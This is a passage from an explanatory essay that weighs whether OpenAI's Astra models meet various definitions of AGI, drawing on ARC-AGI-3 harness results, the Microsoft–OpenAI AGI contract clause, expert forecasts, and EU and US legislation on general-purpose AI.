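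Forrester, a research and consulting firm, did publish a standard in advance. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected AGI to arrive in stages, and it judges that Astra has just reached the first, "competent" AGI. But a system at that stage need only work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That is neither general nor autonomous in most people's sense, so the first stage is hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition.

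### Two harnesses, two scores

The best-known evidence about Astra is its result on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran the model on the unpublished games with two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
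| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, kept Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. Outsiders can't read this reasoning. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

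Someone who loses her train of thought after every move can still finish a game if she writes excellent notes, but she will spend much of her time working out what she was doing. The standard harness tests this note-taking skill as well as the ability to learn a game. This probably explains why more reasoning generally helped Astra so much there and made hardly any difference with the adapter.

The people in ARC Prize's study could remember their own thoughts, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison between Astra and humans. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also supports using the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under its conditions, deciding for itself what is worth writing down. It now publishes both scores.

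Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, though news outlets, including The Next Web, have often compared them directly. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. That is still a very large rise, especially as GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% earlier in the year, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

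With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. For anyone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence, this efficiency is more impressive than the score, because it shows how little experience Astra needed.

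In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for objects, positions, rules and plans. In one entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. A system that looked up stored answers would not need such notes. They suggest that Astra was working out the rules of each game. Maudlin wants this kind of evidence about process, which a score alone cannot provide.

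ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was still lacking.

### The model or the whole system

Customers of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's coding product, Codex, get something closer to the system that scored 99.9% than to the one that scored 62.7%. OpenAI says both products use the same two settings as the adapter, and these are documented features that any developer can switch on. This blurs The Next Web's distinction between the assembled system that scored 99.9% and the model that OpenAI sells.

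In PRO-LONG, a harness with tools, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game, it built one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no way to run code.

Tools can also greatly improve a weaker model's score. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the standard harness but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report that Opus 5 also cleared every level with their harness, using ordinary tools for searching files and running scripts. If clearing these games were enough for AGI, Opus 5 with Nvidia's harness would have as good a claim to it as the model Huang congratulated.

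OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", so its definition covers the whole assembly, including the tools. A capacity definition such as Chollet's requires more care, because engineers who write a harness for these games do some of the adapting themselves. A memory that OpenAI built for all kinds of work doesn't raise that problem. It therefore matters how much of the harness was made for the test, and ARC Prize could find out by running the same harness on tasks those engineers had never considered.

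### Scores from November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 79% with the standard set-up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, so GPT-6.2 ranks above Fable 5.2 there but below it with the standard set-up.

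By then the page listed six models from three companies above 96%. A test on which all the leading models score nearly full marks can no longer show which of them learns best. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that it only matched Fable 5.2 on one general index of AI ability and was three points behind on another, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

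The same firm had found a similar contrast in September, The Next Web reports. The first Astra scored 61 on its index, the same as the model it replaced, even though its ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness was eight times as high. Astra was better than its predecessor at long office tasks and made up fewer answers, but it was worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a capacity that all these tasks draw on, Astra should have improved at all of them. The declines suggest that part of its gain was specific to certain kinds of problem. The index may contain too many tests of things Astra's predecessor already did well, but that would not easily explain why Astra did worse on some tasks.

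### Evidence about other models

The AGI Society, which found no generally accepted test for AGI, also pointed out that it is easy to credit Astra with a proof that another model produced. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. Only this later work is evidence about Astra, although the proof itself is evidence of what OpenAI can build.

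Sceptics can make the same mistake. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had spent the weekend getting GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he had supervised it for three hours. His experience is at best weak evidence about that model's successor.

Results from an older model are some evidence about a newer one, because new models usually keep most of their predecessors' abilities. The AGI Society relies on this when it cites earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, a test of whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain. But Astra scored lower than earlier models on several of Artificial Analysis's tests, so results from Astra itself are still better evidence.

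OpenAI's own figures also need some care. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five results after publication. OpenAI changed Astra's rate of made-up answers from 4.2% to 2% and back, and lowered the mathematics score of a rival, Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% before raising it to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version and the set-up. Such variation is common in many tests but doesn't explain the drop of nearly ten points in Fable 5.1's score.

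### Verdicts on Astra

In the table below, "untested" means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. For the charter's and ARC Prize's definitions, the relevant results cover only part of what each definition requires.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence at almost any information task a person can describe | Results in mathematics, software, science and office work | Met |
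| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks, judged by strong results in many fields | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and high scores in science | Met, on their reading of "almost all" |
| Forrester, first stage | Effective work in one domain under close supervision | Learned games and wrote its own tools | Met, barely |
| Turing's game | Passing for human in typed conversation | Only results from earlier models | Untested |
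| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | The median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Many high scores, but no comparison with skilled adults across most tasks | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Untested |
| Huang, March 2026 | Creating a $1 billion company | None so far | Untested |
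| ARC Prize | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on one set of games, with fewer actions than people on most levels | Untested beyond the games |
| Burnell and colleagues | At least the human median on all ten faculties | No profile | Untested |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar house | No trial with a robot | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten mental abilities | Loses what it learns when a run ends; still makes up many answers | Not met |
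| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | None on launch day, as far as Marcus knew; progress since on checking proofs | Not met so far |

The verdicts are firm only for the most lenient definitions, which a few broad successes are enough to meet, and the strictest, which one clear failure is enough to miss. Definitions that use the word "most" fall in between, and applying them requires measuring a large and representative sample of tasks. That is expensive, and no one has done it for Astra.

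Some of the conflicts would remain even if everyone had complete evidence. Forrester could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues on every fact about Astra's memory and still assess it differently. Forrester says that Astra loses what it learns in a session once the run ends, but counts learning within the session. The ten-ability definition includes a separate score for long-term storage of new memories. Brockman might take a third position, that saved notes are memory enough. Chen and colleagues could also accept that Astra has written no Pulitzer-worthy book and still call it generally intelligent, since hardly any human has written one either.

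Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra. If Brockman had used OpenAI's charter to defend his view, he and Johnson would have disagreed about how much paid work Astra can do better than people, and neither could have proved their case from the published scores.

The bet between Marcus and Brundage involves both kinds of conflict. People can disagree about whether its tasks are a sensible standard for AGI, but whether Astra can do them is a question of fact. One task is to translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof a few days after Marcus wrote that no AI, to his knowledge, had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is a good reason for the judges to try that task soon, though it was only one proof and came from a model made by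 Astra's own company.

### Experiments that would fill the gaps

Researchers could test Astra against the charter by drawing 400 recent pieces of paid work at random, with better-paid work more likely to be chosen. Both Astra and experienced workers would do each piece, and clients would choose the better result without knowing who had produced it. With 400 pieces, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a win rate of 60% would be convincing evidence that Astra outperforms people at most work of the kind sampled. Work that takes months and physical work such as roofing would need separate trials.

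Applying ARC Prize's definition requires tests of learning that don't look like games. Researchers could invent a language, a set of customs regulations and a system of musical notation, then count how many examples Astra and human volunteers need before they can use each reliably. They could also add chance to the games or change the goal halfway through. If Astra kept its lead over people, that would be strong evidence of a broad capacity to learn, but if it fell far behind, Marcus's doubts about robustness would look justified.

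Nobody knows how people would do under the conditions of the standard harness, but ARC Prize could find out with a relay in which a new volunteer takes over after every move, with only the record of moves and earlier players' notes. If such teams scored 90%, Astra's 62.7% would point to a real weakness in deciding what to write down, but if they scored 40%, most people would stop holding the 62.7% against it.

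To test Astra against the definitions based on human abilities, researchers could carry out the comparison that Burnell and colleagues have proposed. Toby Walsh's prediction would be the easiest to check. Teachers could list simple tasks that eight-year-olds can do, researchers could confirm the list with a class of children that age, and anyone with a subscription could then give Astra the same tasks. Tasks done on a screen should be scored separately from those that need hands, because otherwise the result would mainly reflect Astra's lack of a body.

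## What depends on the definition: contracts, forecasts and law

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft did not change when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI six months earlier and a panel of experts had agreed, their revenue-sharing agreement would have ended. A great deal of money depended on the term for nearly seven years, which anyone who calls AGI only a label needs to explain.

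### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019, OpenAI planned to pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as its July announcement called them, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's licence would not cover anything that counted as AGI. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

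This let one party reduce the other's rights by applying a vague phrase. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

A later agreement, from 2023, apparently made an early declaration of AGI much harder. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents that tied AGI to the maximum profits OpenAI owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Summaries of this report differ on whether AI systems had to earn those profits or only be capable of earning them. The passage that Willison quotes requires only "the ability to generate" the profits, so a convincing forecast might have been enough. According to The Decoder, the systems had to actually generate the returns and also outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029,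 so under that version a declaration would have been many years away.

The profit threshold makes sense as protection for investors. If Microsoft lost its rights only after OpenAI could pay it everything it was owed, an early declaration of AGI could harm Microsoft much less. But profit is a strange measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre product that everyone buys, or earn nothing from a brilliant one it gives away. Fletcher and Khan also ask how an AGI would "generate" the profit, since a company's income depends on much besides its model.

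In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again, requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). A verified declaration would end the revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its right to be the only cloud company selling API access to OpenAI's models. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if they were AGI.

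OpenAI was paying Microsoft roughly 20% of its revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, so the panel's verdict would have decided which company got about $2 billion of every $10 billion OpenAI took in. Transformer found it unclear what definition the panel would use. In February 2026 the companies confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but they did not state the definition.

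Two months later they replaced the condition with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

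| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the companies did not announce | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| April 2026 | No AGI condition in the announced terms | Nobody |

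The companies had, in effect, applied Chalmers's test to their own contract. Without the word "AGI", they still had to agree on how long and how much Microsoft would be paid, and whether OpenAI could sell through other cloud companies, but they could do that without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### Who may declare AGI

Everyone with a say in the old arrangement had an interest in whether AGI was judged to have been reached. If it was, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would have lost that income, though it would have recovered some indirectly through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do. Under the October terms, that describes Microsoft's incentives better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict.

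Outsiders also had an interest in what counted as AGI. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, claimed in a court filing that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. If a court had accepted this and applied the original licence terms, Microsoft would have had no right to models it was already selling. A contract that uses a disputed term can leave a judge to decide what it means. A Reuters column, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, predicted that the secrecy of the agreement and the sums at stake made a legal dispute almost inevitable.

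An independent panel deals with only part of the problem. Its members might have had no stake in the answer, but if the companies had given them the charter's definition, they would still have had to decide whether "most" work meant most jobs or most wages. They would also have needed evidence about a large sample of paid work, which nobody has collected even for Astra.

Aguilera Briones proposes asking five things about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it. He stresses that a company's profiting from its definition doesn't make the definition false, but he thinks it is less suitable as a public standard, much as people would distrust a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. He worries most about countries that import both the technology and its categories, and wants their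 institutions to be able to contest a foreign company's threshold before building policy on it.

OpenAI's next goal would do badly on these questions. According to The Decoder, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said they want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" then. OpenAI would therefore choose the standard for its own system after seeing what the system can do.

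Since April 2026, an announcement of AGI has had no known effect on what OpenAI owes Microsoft. Under the earlier October terms, lawyers might have had to argue over whether September's "Welcome to the AGI era" counted as a declaration, especially as Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI.

### How the question changes the forecast

In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave very different dates for what sounds like the same event. Their median date for an even chance of unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Their median date for an even chance of the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

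Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. They asked when every occupation would become fully *automatable*, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues instead take full automation to require companies to deploy the machines, so they attribute the later date partly to economics, which would make the gap a forecast of slow adoption.

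Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including coordinating the other tasks, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The two dates should therefore be close together, and the 69-year gap mainly reflects how people respond to questions. Perhaps "every task" made researchers think of benchmark problems, while "occupations" reminded them of surgeons and plumbers. Nobody should read the results as a prediction that machines will master every task in 2047 and then take another 69 years to master every job.

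This gap is larger than the shift in either forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT appeared between them, and the median moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Sarma and colleagues report that the way a question is framed can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. For instance, asking how likely something is by a given year can produce a different forecast from asking when it will become 50% likely.

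Both dates are now poor guides to expert opinion because the researchers answered before reasoning models existed. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the survey as the most recent large one.

Forecasting websites avoid some of this trouble by stating in advance what will settle each question. Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, and both require a single system to meet every condition.

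| Metaculus question | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Pass a typed Turing test; work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to; do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam; learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound; assemble a detailed model car from instructions; score highly on a broad exam of knowledge and on programming problems |

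Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2028, but expects robots to stay clumsy until 2040, should give an early date for the easier question and a late date for the harder one. Reporting either as "the date of AGI" would misrepresent the forecast. Sarma and colleagues say that estimates on such questions have fallen from about fifty years away to about five, even for questions that require robotics.

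Forecasters can disagree even when the rules are clear. Sarma and colleagues find that people who share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. Wording does not explain why some of them expect present methods to keep improving and others expect these methods to stop improving.

### Laws that avoid the term, and laws that use it

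The European Union's AI Act regulates any "general-purpose AI model" without using the term AGI. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks. The definition does not refer to human intelligence, so an official can apply it without deciding whether a model is as intelligent as a person.

"Significant generality" is still vague, and companies need to know whether they have legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per adjustable setting for each piece of text the model reads. A model with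 a billion settings would then pass the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of text.

The Commission calls this figure an "imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the threshold. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it competently does a wide range of tasks. The Commission also changed the figure after a public consultation, because some of the examples behind its original proposal were academic research models that it did not think the law should cover.

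Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

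American lawmakers have been readier to use the term AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Congress's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), which would create an AGI steering committee at the Department of Defense. The bill defines AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". In December the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, wrote a similar committee into law. It refers to AGI several times without defining it.

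The omission probably does little harm. The committee has to study technologies that could lead to AGI, plan for systems that "approach or achieve" it, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its members can do that work while disagreeing about where AGI begins, because no one's legal rights change when a system qualifies.

A ban is different. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose that nobody may develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". But their definition does not require a machine to surpass people. It includes any system that thinks at least as well as humans do in many different areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call such a system AGI. (A separate part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.)

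Chen and colleagues think that existing language models have human-level intelligence. If a court read the bill's definition as they read "AGI", the bill would outlaw products that companies sell today. If the court instead required full marks on the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, the bill would outlaw none of those products. The words "easily be modified" could also extend the bill to a model that falls short of the definition on its own but meets it with a better harness.

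### Drawing a line without a theory of intelligence

Lawyers can reply that they don't need philosophers to settle any of this. Some crop insurance pays farmers when rainfall at a named weather station drops below a stated number of millimetres, without the insurer having to define drought. Occasionally a farmer with dry fields gets nothing because a storm passed over the station, but both sides accepted that risk in exchange for a rule anyone can check.

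A contract or law about AI can do the same. The reported $100 billion threshold would have worked this way if the parties had made clear whether the money had to be earned or only be attainable. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans when AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or when it automates more than half of AI research. Officials could watch for either without deciding whether the system responsible was AGI.

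This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that society must agree on what intelligence is before it can regulate AI. It is a weaker defence of clauses like the one in the 2019 contract, which stipulated a definition that nobody knew how to apply. A useful threshold has to be checkable and has to track what people care about. Training compute is fairly easy to check, but it tracks capability only roughly, since better methods may let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. The Commission's exceptions correct some of the resulting mistakes, but officials who apply them have to judge "significant generality" again, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

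Aguilera Briones thinks people should settle the definition of AGI before they judge claims that it has arrived or apply laws and contracts that depend on it. He limits this to cases where AGI itself is the condition, so researchers can study whether a system behaves safely without deciding whether it is AGI.
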